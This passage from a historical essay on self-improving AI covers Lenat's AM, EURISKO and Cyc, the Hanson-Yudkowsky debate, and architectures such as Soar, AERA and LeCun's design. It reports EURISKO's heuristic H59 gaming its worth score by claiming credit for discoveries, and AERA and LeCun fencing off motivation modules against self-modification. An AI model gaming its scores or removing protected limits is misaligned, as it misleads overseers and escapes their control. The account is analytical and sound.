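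AM eventually stopped making discoveries. As it built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page of code, and the same kinds of edit seldom produced anything useful at that length. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but the automated super-mathematicians never appeared.

Other researchers could not easily find out why, because Lenat had not published the code. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that his written account was too vague for anyone to rebuild the program. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure, since nobody had run the follow-up studies that would explain its successes and failures. Haase gave Lenat more credit for trying to explain what went wrong, in a field that usually dropped a project after a few good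 examples. But the explanation was largely Lenat's own, and outsiders could not test it on the original program.

### Heuristics for finding heuristics

AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. Lenat reasoned that if heuristics could improve mathematical concepts, they could also improve other heuristics, including the ones for finding heuristics.

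At first the results were terrible. In *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), Lenat explains that Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a short Lisp function often gives another meaningful function. Heuristics lack this natural fit. Many of them contained more than a page of code, and small changes almost always made them useless or worse.

Lenat solved this by changing how EURISKO represented heuristics. The journalist George Johnson compared a EURISKO concept to a box with slots for different kinds of information. Lenat split each heuristic across dozens of these slots, with separate ones for when the rule might be relevant, how much time it needed, what it should print and what new concepts it should define. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce sensible new rules again.

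In one case, EURISKO learned from a mistake. A heuristic had worked many times, so EURISKO followed another heuristic and made the first one more general by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version seemed relevant much more often but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each rule only some chance of taking effect, recorded how they did, and eventually kept two.

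The program also modified its own code. For example, it found that one Lisp test for equality was a faster and stricter version of another, and it began to swap them. The swaps occasionally improved its methods but also caused many bugs. Lenat had written EURISKO's top-level control procedure, which controlled when those methods were used, in a form the program could edit. He hoped the program would improve this procedure too, but its changes always caused bugs.

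### Winning at Traveller

EURISKO's most famous success came in a tournament for *Traveller*, a science-fiction game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat had never played, but he typed in 146 concepts describing the ships, weapons and types of damage. A ship had about 50 settings with roughly ten values each, so there were about 10^50 possible ships, too many to try.

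The program started from a fleet of 20 large ships, similar to most players' fleets. It altered the designs, simulated a battle and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It wrote rules that would have favoured the winner, checked them against earlier battles and used those that held true to guide its next changes. One rule was that the best choice is nearly always close to an extreme, but not quite at it. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

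In a typical battle, the opponent's 20 large ships sank 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5 of their own. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO's second opponent worked this out in advance and resigned without firing a shot. EURISKO won the 1981 tournament and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

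Much of this success came from loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that such discoveries had little to do with real naval warfare.

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, mostly overnight, and every morning he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he understood and liked. He was doing much of the judging of which new ideas were worth keeping, a step that AI research agents still found difficult in 2026.

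EURISKO's results in other fields were mixed. It helped design a three-dimensional circuit element that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, and 200 of them proved interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to the mathematics it was studying. Lenat thought this might be because mathematicians had already explored that area thoroughly, or because he had represented it too rigidly.

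### The rule that took the credit

EURISKO gave each concept a worth score from 0 to 1,000 and relied more on heuristics with high scores. One of the first heuristics it invented, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but could not work out what was so good about it. He eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

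Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents are similarly unable to modify its benchmarks. H59 cheated without being intelligent or intending to deceive anyone, because EURISKO favoured rules with high scores and cheating was the easiest way to get one.

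Another odd rule was that all heuristics invented by EURISKO were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, this rule was one of the first EURISKO deleted.

### From better representation to more knowledge

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's success to the close match between Lisp and mathematics. AM lost its main advantage when it moved on to ideas that could no longer be expressed briefly in Lisp. Lenat and Brown also noticed that AM's code for vague ideas such as "similar to" and "not often" contained much knowledge about mathematics that Lenat had put there without realising it.

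EURISKO's slots restored the match, but the program needed a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, on average. It too eventually stopped making discoveries, because its stock of rules for finding heuristics was also limited. Adding another level of rules only postponed the problem.

This is good evidence that a program that improves by changing its own methods needs a way of writing them down in which a small change usually gives another sensible method. In systems such as AlphaEvolve, the language model meets this need instead.

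The mathematician Stephen Wolfram (2023) recalled in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat expected EURISKO to be able to reason about anything. Lenat believed that it should reason as people do if it had the knowledge they have, so he concluded that it lacked that knowledge.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explained why knowledge should make learning easier. People usually understand something new by finding something similar they already know and noting the differences. A doctor who doesn't know how to treat an infection might think of it as an invasion, with bacteria as the enemy soldiers and drugs as the weapons. Generals sometimes send infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, so perhaps something similar would work in medicine. A program that knew about both war and medicine could suggest this and make most of the substitutions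 itself.

A program that knows only a few hundred things will rarely find a good match, but one that knows millions often will. In their words, "the more we know, the more we can learn." Not every match is useful, and they gave the example that juries and doughnuts both come in twelves.

Four years later, Lenat (1989) estimated in *When Will Machines Learn?* that EURISKO contained roughly ten thousand pieces of knowledge and a six-year-old had about a billion. He saw two ways to close the gap. Engineers could work out everything evolution has built into a newborn child, put it in a robot and let the robot grow up. Or they could "prime the pump" by typing in tens of millions of things that everybody knows, after which the machine could learn the rest by reading and asking questions.

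Lenat did not think a machine could start by reading, because it would need common sense to understand the text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" are the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell the difference. Lenat thought people would have to write this kind of knowledge down for the machine.

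The argument has two weak points. EURISKO's record shows that it stalled, but not that it stalled because it lacked everyday knowledge. Lenat thought its lack of common sense had helped it in the fleet game, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. The argument also assumes that a machine has to understand text before it can learn from it. But a machine might start with a very poor grasp of language and improve its reading and its knowledge together. Large language models later learned a great deal from text without a hand-written knowledge base.

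### How Cyc represents common sense

Lenat began the project in 1984 at MCC, a Texas research consortium funded by American companies. He called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia", though it mostly contains what encyclopedias leave out. For example, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) mentions that you have to be awake to eat and that you can't remember events that haven't happened yet. It also mentions that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

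Cyc's ontology distinguishes individuals, such as France, from collections, such as all trees. A program needs this distinction to know that a fact about a typical tree applies to a particular oak, but a fact about the number of trees in the world does not. The ontology also reduces the number of facts people have to enter. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. Lenat's team entered one general rule, that two professions are probably independent unless one is a type of the other, instead of stating for hundreds of thousands of pairs that, for example, surgeons are rarely masons.

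The team first used boxes with slots, as in EURISKO, but these couldn't easily express a relation among three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or what one government believes another wants. They moved to CycL, a language based on formal logic. In simplified CycL, `(isa Rex Dog)` means that Rex is a dog, and `(genls Dog Mammal)` means that all dogs are mammals. A general rule about these two relations lets Cyc conclude `(isa Rex Mammal)`.

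Most of what Cyc contains is true only by default, and only in some situations. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore puts each assertion in one or more contexts, called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. In one microtheory vampires exist, and in another nobody can see anything because it is dark. These do not contradict the everyday microtheories, because their assertions apply only in their own contexts.

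A standard example of Cyc's reasoning involves a photograph captioned "Someone watching his daughter take her first step". If a user searches for pictures of a smiling adult, Cyc can connect the caption to the search, even though no word in the caption matches "smiling" or "adult".

1. Parents love their children, so the man loves the girl.
2. A child's first step is a big accomplishment, so the girl is accomplishing something big.
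3. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something big, so the man is happy.
4. People smile when they are happy, so the man is smiling.
5. Only adults have children, so the man is an adult.

If the caption added that the man had just lost his job, Cyc would also have a reason to think he wasn't smiling. Cyc handles such conflicts by collecting the arguments for and against a conclusion and comparing them. The team had first given each assertion a numerical probability, but they didn't really know the probabilities, and the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

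Searching through a million assertions for a chain like this one can take a very long time. Cyc had about two dozen specialised methods for common types of inference by 1989, and more than a thousand by 2017. Lenat gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its assertions to gain speed and a more expressive language.

### Waiting for 1 September 1994

In 1989 Lenat reported that Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994, or about 50 million. He predicted that at roughly that point it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts than to keep entering knowledge by hand. He gave "September 1, 1994," partly as a joke, as his answer to the question in his paper's title, which was when machines would learn.

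He had some reason for optimism. He reported that each new fact was taking less work to enter, because more of the concepts it needed were already in the knowledge base. He had worried that the knowledge base would become more confused as it grew, because people would enter the same facts under different names or use the same name for different things.

But the takeover by automated learning didn't happen. In 1995, the year after it was due, Lenat reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written assertions and 100,000 concepts. He wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" at which it could support machine learning and language understanding, and he had high hopes for the next ten years. He described a million assertions as the original goal, although in 1989 he had written of tens of millions of facts. The two counts may not measure quite the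 same thing, and Lenat considered the exact number unimportant, since one good general rule can replace a million specific ones. Still, at the rate he reported, 50 million assertions would have taken 5,000 person-years.

People kept adding to Cyc for decades. It had about 24.5 million assertions by 2017 and later reached about 30 million, which took an estimated $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. At a meeting in 1983, Lenat and several leading AI researchers had estimated that the project would need between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years. Cyc received that much work but still did not begin to learn mostly by itself.

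In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said most of what remained to be added to Cyc belonged to particular fields, such as finance or oncology. Cyc had helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. It had also spotted a possible case of insider trading by inferring from an old organisational chart that two people sat next to each other and so probably knew each other. But to prepare Cyc for a new customer, staff at Lucid, the company selling it, still interviewed experts and went through the customer's documents.

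So Cyc became a useful product but did not educate itself. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a catastrophic failure, partly because it never developed on its own. The psychologist Gary Marcus was less critical. He told MIT Technology Review that Cyc had a reputation for being unwieldy but was a serious attempt to deal with the subtlety of everyday reasoning. In 2023, Marcus and Lenat proposed combining Cyc's strengths with those of language models.

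The failed prediction counts more against Lenat's plan than against his general idea that a machine must know a lot before it can learn quickly. That idea may be right even if typed assertions are a poor way to give a machine knowledge. Lenat had named a size at which Cyc's learning should speed up. If defenders say Cyc was still too small, and raise that number whenever Cyc approaches it, the claim can't be tested.

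### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI system might suddenly improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, which he thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but he thought Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson replied in a post titled *I Heart Cyc* that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat had drawn from it.

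Hanson took that lesson to mean that architecture, the overall design of a mind, is overrated, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If so, he argued, a sudden explosion is less likely, because millions of pieces of knowledge have to come from many people over many years, while one small team might produce a brilliant new design quickly. He admitted that Cyc had only a small fraction of human common sense and gave little reason for optimism about human-level AI arriving soon, but he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge.

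Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing all the English names in an AI system with random symbols to see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, he thought, but it would have no knowledge of the real world. He compared Cyc to a chimpanzee trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", which would still know nothing about France.

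Hanson objected that this test was unfair, because a person who heard and spoke random symbols in place of words couldn't hold a conversation either. He also thought it was too early to rule out answering questions as a first step, since nobody knew which weak abilities would lead to stronger ones.

The photograph example suggests that each was partly right. If random symbols replaced "smile", "happy" and the rest, Cyc would reach the same conclusion in the same five steps, so its reasoning doesn't depend on the English names. But the conclusion would be that one symbol applies to another, and nothing in Cyc would connect either with a face. The person who reads the answer makes that connection. This matters little when a doctor is searching medical records, but a great deal if the machine is supposed to learn about the world by itself.

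In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay from the same debate, Yudkowsky distinguished knowledge, such as how gravity works, from the algorithms needed to acquire and use it. He argued that people overlook these algorithms because they can't observe them in their own heads. If programmers type in what looks like knowledge but leave out the algorithms, the result is "only a tape recorder playing back human words", however much they type. He expected an explosion to begin when an AI could rewrite these algorithms, for example by inventing a better way to store its own memories.

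Cyc's history supports the first half of this argument, since thirty million assertions did not produce a machine that learns. It doesn't support the second half, because the failure of one way of supplying content doesn't show that a better architecture would bring sudden and enormous gains. Hanson's conclusion doesn't follow from the importance of content alone, either. Knowledge may take years to collect, but a machine can copy it in minutes, and a system that found a much faster way to collect it could still pull ahead.

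In 2010 Hanson gave another reason to doubt that redesigning a mind would bring sudden gains, comparing minds to cities. New York works well because people have got many details right over a long time, and no planner with a grand theory could suddenly produce a far better city. Minds also have many interdependent parts, so he expected them to improve gradually too.

EURISKO fits this description rather well. It improved through small changes to small pieces, and its attempts to change its own control procedure always produced bugs. Yudkowsky instead attributed its limits to a lack of insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search, as calculus does for many problems in physics. On this account, EURISKO did lack knowledge, as Lenat believed, but a million everyday facts about things like peanut butter and tables would not have supplied it.

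## Does a self-improving machine need a designed cognitive architecture?

Lenat decided that EURISKO had stalled because it knew too little. Other researchers have thought that a machine mainly needs the right overall design, and that nobody could produce that design without first understanding how minds work. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves used this idea to argue against Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity.

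### The complexity brake

Their argument is about software, and it has five steps.

1. Faster computers won't bring about a singularity by themselves, because running today's programs faster does not make them more intelligent.
2. People would therefore have to write much more capable programs.
3. To do that, they would need a "prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".
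4. Scientists have barely begun to gain this understanding, and each advance shows them that the brain is more complicated than they thought.
5. So a singularity is probably a very long way off.

Allen and Greaves called the problem in step 4 the "complexity brake". The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Brain science also advances irregularly, through unpredictable insights, but it would have to speed up enormously to meet Kurzweil's date.

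The brake resembles the diminishing returns that economists measure, but Allen and Greaves did not measure it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* points out that progress can be slow and the goal distant, but that this doesn't establish whether people will reach the goal by a particular year. It also notes that, instead of step 3, people might duplicate a brain or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that duplicating a brain would require nearly as much understanding, and that AI research was nowhere near building an equivalent.

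*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, quotes Kurzweil's published reply. He wrote that a brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of information about how to build it. He concluded that the brain must repeat a small number of designs many times. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognising units, so researchers would need to understand the unit and how the units connect, rather than 100 trillion separate details.

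This reduces the amount there is to learn, but a short design can still be hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people were still discovering how to play well after more than two thousand years. The genome also leaves out everything a brain learns from experience. Kurzweil admitted this and answered that an AI can learn from experience too, which is probably more important than his estimate of the genome.

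### Building a mind without understanding one

The writer Lincoln Cannon rejected step 3. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that a good enough scanner could record a brain in detail, and a computer could then run the recording, even if nobody knew why it worked. In an analogy that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves had already argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Cannon replied that scanners might eventually record the brain's activity as well as its structure.

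Even if he is right, a very faithful copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original, as Chalmers noted. To make it more intelligent, someone would have to know what to change. People could pause the copy, alter it and restart it, which they can't do with a living brain, but they would be trying changes to a system they did not understand. Copying could therefore avoid the complexity brake on the way to human-level AI but still face it at the first attempt at self-improvement.

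Training is a more promising way to avoid having to design a cognitive architecture. Engineers write a learning procedure, and the procedure finds the algorithms. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes that brains work this way too, with evolution supplying only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. If so, scientists need to understand much less before they can build something similar. Developers built large language models without first having a theory of human cognition.

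In 1977, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly" (quoted in Rapaport, 2023, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*). Engineers did need to know something about lift, though. The equivalent knowledge for minds might be a theory of which parts a thinking machine needs and how they should work together, which researchers on cognitive architectures have been trying to develop for decades.

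### One decision in Soar

Soar is one of the oldest cognitive architectures still in use. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird describes an architecture as everything in an agent that does not depend on the task, including its memories, the form of its data, its basic processes and its connections to the outside world. Programmers then add the knowledge for a particular job.

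Soar has a working memory for the current situation and goals, and three long-term memories. One stores rules for acting, one stores facts, and one stores snapshots of past situations. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an old puzzle to explain how these memories produce a decision. A player has a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a supply of water, and must measure out exactly 1 litre. Suppose both jugs hold 3 litres.

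1. **Input.** Soar records the amount in each jug in working memory, next to the goal.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions match the situation fires at once. Some rules propose possible actions, called operators, such as emptying the small jug or pouring it into the large one. Others express preferences among them.
3. **Selection.** Soar uses the preferences to choose one operator.
4. **Application.** More rules carry out the choice. If Soar pours the small jug into the large one, the large jug takes 2 litres and 1 litre is left, which solves the puzzle.
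5. **Output.** Soar sends out any commands, for example to a robot arm, and starts the next cycle.

When Soar can't choose between several operators, it reaches an "impasse" and creates a substate, in which the problem is how to break the tie. It runs the same five-step cycle there. If it has rules for looking ahead, it can simulate each action in turn and find that pouring leaves 1 litre. It then returns this result to the original problem and discards the substate.

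A process called chunking then turns the reasoning behind the result into a new rule, roughly that if each jug contains 3 litres and the goal is 1 litre, pouring the small jug into the large one is best. The next time, Soar makes the choice without an impasse.

Chunking lets Soar learn from its own thinking on any task that programmers can describe in rules, but it mostly saves Soar from repeating reasoning it could already do. Soar gets better at tasks this way without being able to improve the architecture its designers built. Laird writes that learning cannot change the modules or the connections between them. An agent also can't directly inspect or alter Soar's records of how recently and how often it has used a memory, although these records affect what it remembers.

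Soar has also had the problem that worried Lenat. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) notes that Soar agents come without general knowledge, as Laird has acknowledged. People have usually had to write the rules by hand.

Researchers have recently begun to get this knowledge from language models. Yuan and colleagues had one model write Soar rules from a plain-language description of the jug puzzle, ran the rules in Soar, and had a second model suggest corrections based on the results. The models produced working rules more than 86 percent of the time, but the solutions took about twice as many cycles as the best possible one. They tested only this one family of puzzles. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, Soar queries a language model whenever it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule, so a bad answer might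 become permanent too.

### Yudkowsky's levels

Unlike Soar's designers, who were interested in general intelligence, Yudkowsky had an intelligence explosion in mind. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described intelligence as the work of many specialised parts that depend on one another. If a body loses its heart, he pointed out, it stops working rather than becoming less efficient. He thought AI had failed so far because of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would explain intelligence.

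Yudkowsky's design has five levels, each built on the one below. The lowest level is ordinary code. The next is sensory modalities such as vision, then concepts, then thoughts, which combine concepts, and finally deliberation, which strings thoughts together to solve a problem. A machine might see a red shape, recognise a cube, think that the cube is out of reach, and work out that it could stand on a box. Early AI researchers had left out the senses because they assumed reasoning didn't need them. He thought this was a mistake and that human concepts use the sensory machinery.

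Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it had to produce a lot of complicated machinery, each piece useful for some other reason, before general intelligence appeared. A human designer could instead start with crude versions of all the necessary parts. Yudkowsky thought the result might be a "complete but imbecilic mind", which would still have a little intelligence it could use to help build the rest of itself.

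The paper clearly explains how a seed AI might get started, but it doesn't give a way to tell how crude the parts can be before the process fails. A mind too stupid to improve its own vision will stay stupid. Nobody built a machine to this plan, so there are no results to compare with EURISKO's.

### OpenCog and a language for rewriting knowledge

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues wrote OpenCog, an open software framework meant to lead to AI at the human level and beyond. Its central component, the Atomspace, stores knowledge as a network. Unlike links in an ordinary network, which connect only items, a link in the Atomspace can also connect to another link. The Atomspace can therefore store a statement about a statement, for example that Anna believes the cat is on the chair.

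A newer version, Hyperon, adds a programming language called MeTTa. MeTTa programs are pieces of the network, so they can examine and rewrite each other or themselves. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) proposes writing the system's learning methods in MeTTa and expresses the hope that bodies of knowledge could use it to "flexibly self-transform". *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that the developers considered existing databases but decided that their requirements were too unusual.

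Lenat found that EURISKO could improve its heuristics only after he put them in a form where small edits made sense. MeTTa takes the same idea much further. But a machine that can edit everything still needs a way to find the edits that help, and a language does not provide one. Members of the project have used the older OpenCog code for practical work. The two Hyperon papers mainly describe a design and its foundations, and do not show a system getting better at improving itself.

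### AERA's two conversations

The most impressive demonstration came from Iceland. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes an architecture called AERA. It starts from a "seed", a small amount of code containing a few commands, some categories for what it perceives and a few goals. It then writes its own knowledge as many small models of cause and effect. One such model might be that a cube moves with the hand holding it. AERA uses these models to predict and plan, and keeps only the ones that predict well.

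"Bounded" in the title refers partly to a safety measure. The designers did not let AERA rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations, because it could then have removed the limits they had set.

In tests, a prototype called S1 watched two people talk in a simulated video call, with objects on a table between them. In the first experiment, one person told the other to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them in various places. After watching for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, S1 could take over from either person without making a mistake. It had learned that it needed to grab an object before moving it, and what "it" meant in a sentence like "put it there".

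The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied. After about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, S1 again made no errors in either role. In one interview, the interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the early questions, which S1 had not encountered before. S1 predicted that the interview would run over its time limit, and interrupted.

This was remarkable for 2013, though the setting was narrow. In the first experiment, S1 watched two of its own developers, and the researchers counted errors from videos. More importantly, Nivel and colleagues had built a way for AERA to model its own operation and use the model to control itself, but they did not use it in S1. So S1 became much better at conversation without changing how it learned, and recursive self-improvement remained a plan.

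### LeCun's learned world model

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks people should design the architecture and leave nearly all of the content to learning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He answered that teenagers already have a model of how the world works, so they can predict, without trying it, that a car taking a bend too fast will leave the road.

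LeCun's architecture has a perception module, a world model that predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module that scores those results, an actor that searches for the actions with the lowest cost, a short-term memory, and a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules to suit the task. The world model predicts an abstract summary of the scene rather than every detail, because a driver, for example, needs to know where the next car will be but not how the leaves on the roadside trees will move. LeCun wanted part of the cost module to be fixed, for much the same reason that AERA's designers protected its motivations.

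In 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested part of this design in a system called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video, and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a picture of the desired result, it planned the movements of arms in laboratories it had not seen. It succeeded 65 to 80 percent of the time at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them in place.

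That is good evidence that a machine can learn a useful world model mostly by watching. It is less clear that the rest of the architecture is right, because V-JEPA 2 lacks most of it. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a difficult task into smaller ones, which would matter most to a machine directing its own improvement. The design also doesn't include a way for the machine to change its own architecture.

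### The argument that no architecture could work

All these projects assume that some design would be good enough. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher best known for his work on ontologies, argue that none would be.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that building a machine as intelligent as a person would require software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, and so a mathematical model that predicts their behaviour. But the brain is a complex system whose behaviour depends on a long history, not just on the last step or two, and averages over time and space lose information that matters. No known mathematics can predict such a system accurately, and even a good approximation will diverge exponentially from reality. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible, and therefore so is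 a singularity. They think the necessary understanding of the mind will never come, whereas Allen and Greaves thought it would take a very long time.

The computer scientist William Rapaport accepts, for the sake of argument, that the brain is a complex system, but he objects to nearly all the rest of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. He argues that most AI researchers only want to simulate what the brain does, not emulate it by reproducing in detail how it works. A calculator, for example, can add without copying the way a person adds. He also argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems perfectly. To show that nobody ever could, they would need a proof like Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They have no such proof and appeal instead to the opinions of eminent physicists.

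Rapaport's best objection is that nobody needs a perfect model. People drive cars, hold conversations and respond to emergencies with very incomplete models of the world, though they make mistakes. A driverless car only has to be safer than human drivers. Every model leaves things out, and a mind that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

The exponential drift is a more serious problem than Rapaport acknowledges, because it affects rough models as well as precise ones. But it only ruins predictions that go uncorrected for a long time. For example, a driver can't predict where the surrounding cars will be in five minutes, but manages by looking again every second.

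One of their more specific claims already looks wrong. They wrote that people could not even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. ChatGPT appeared at about the same time as the book. Rapaport doubted that ChatGPT understood anything, but granted that it arguably gave such responses.

A machine that rewrites itself produces a successor that is also a complex system, and both the machine and its makers may be unable to predict what that successor will do. The machine can still improve by testing the successor and keeping it if it does well. Unpredictability is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants a guarantee about how the successor will behave.

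### Are today's agents cognitive architectures?

Modern AI agents combine a language model with memory, tools and a program that runs them in a loop. By Laird's definition, these agents look rather like cognitive architectures, and most of Soar's parts have a rough counterpart in them.

| Soar | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The text the model is currently processing |
| Memories for facts and past situations | Files, databases and logs that the agent can search |
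| Rules for choosing and carrying out actions | Mostly the model's weights, plus written instructions |
| Output commands | Calls to tools, such as a web browser |
| Impasse and substate | Usually just another attempt, or a request for help |
| Chunking | Saved notes, or code for a skill that worked |

The resemblance is weakest in the last two rows. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with eight general agent-building frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. They warn against matching parts by name. For example, many agents can save their state and resume later, but that is not the same as recognising a particular kind of failure, opening a separate problem to deal with it, and turning the solution into a rule.

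Fan and Lan found pieces of that sequence in different systems. PALADIN classifies tool-use errors and looks up ways to recover from them, Shepherd lets an agent try something and then undo it, and Reflexion changes an agent's later behaviour after a failure. None of the systems they reviewed combined all the steps the way Soar does. They also found programs that redesign an agent between runs, but none in which the agent diagnoses a problem mid-task and replaces its own planner. They describe their ratings as provisional, since only one person assigned them, and they do not assume that adding the missing mechanisms would make agents perform better, which would have to be tested.

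Agents are therefore cognitive architectures in a loose sense. Their structure is simpler than Soar's, but their central component, the language model, is far more capable. This counts against the claim that the architecture has to come first. Engineers trained the language models without a theory of how a mind's parts fit together, then added memory and planning, often arriving at old ideas independently. The machines made some of the additions themselves, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tools and the hyperagents' memory, though people had chosen the overall loop and the tests.

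A self-improving machine needs an architecture in the sense that its parts have to work together somehow, but past work gives little reason to think that people must design a good one in advance. Self-improvement has so far gone further with a crude architecture that the machine can change than with carefully designed ones that it can't. Soar, AERA and LeCun's design all prevent the machine from changing their basic structure. In AERA and LeCun's design, this is partly deliberate, because whoever fixes a machine's motives in place keeps some control over what it does next.

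## Have large language models made this groundwork unnecessary?

Lenat thought that a machine would need tens of millions of hand-entered facts before it could learn much by reading. The developers of large language models skipped that stage and had their systems learn from text from the start. By late 2026 these systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, which settles part of the dispute. But the proofs that people trusted most used a formal language, with definitions that people had worked out by hand.

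### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin", because computing keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical research project, the available computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the methods that can use it pull ahead.

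Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, methods based on how people understand the game lost to deep search in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with search and self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. In vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by people. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and later held the program back. Sutton concluded that people should build in only methods for discovering things, because the world is endlessly complicated.

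Cyc fits this pattern well, although Sutton doesn't mention it. Still, four examples don't prove a general rule, and the winning systems also used some human knowledge. Grandmasters helped tune how Deep Blue scored positions, and Sutton notes that vision networks have a few built-in assumptions about images.

Language models aren't clearly an example of the lesson either. They use huge amounts of computing power, but they learn from what people have written. Sutton himself doubted that they were an example for this reason in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to do better in the end.

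### How a model picks up facts from text

A language model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next word. Suppose it reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 20 percent. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.6. Training changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After many sentences about France, the model may give "Paris" 90 percent, with a penalty of about 0.1. The weights now produce the name of the capital, although nobody entered it as a fact.

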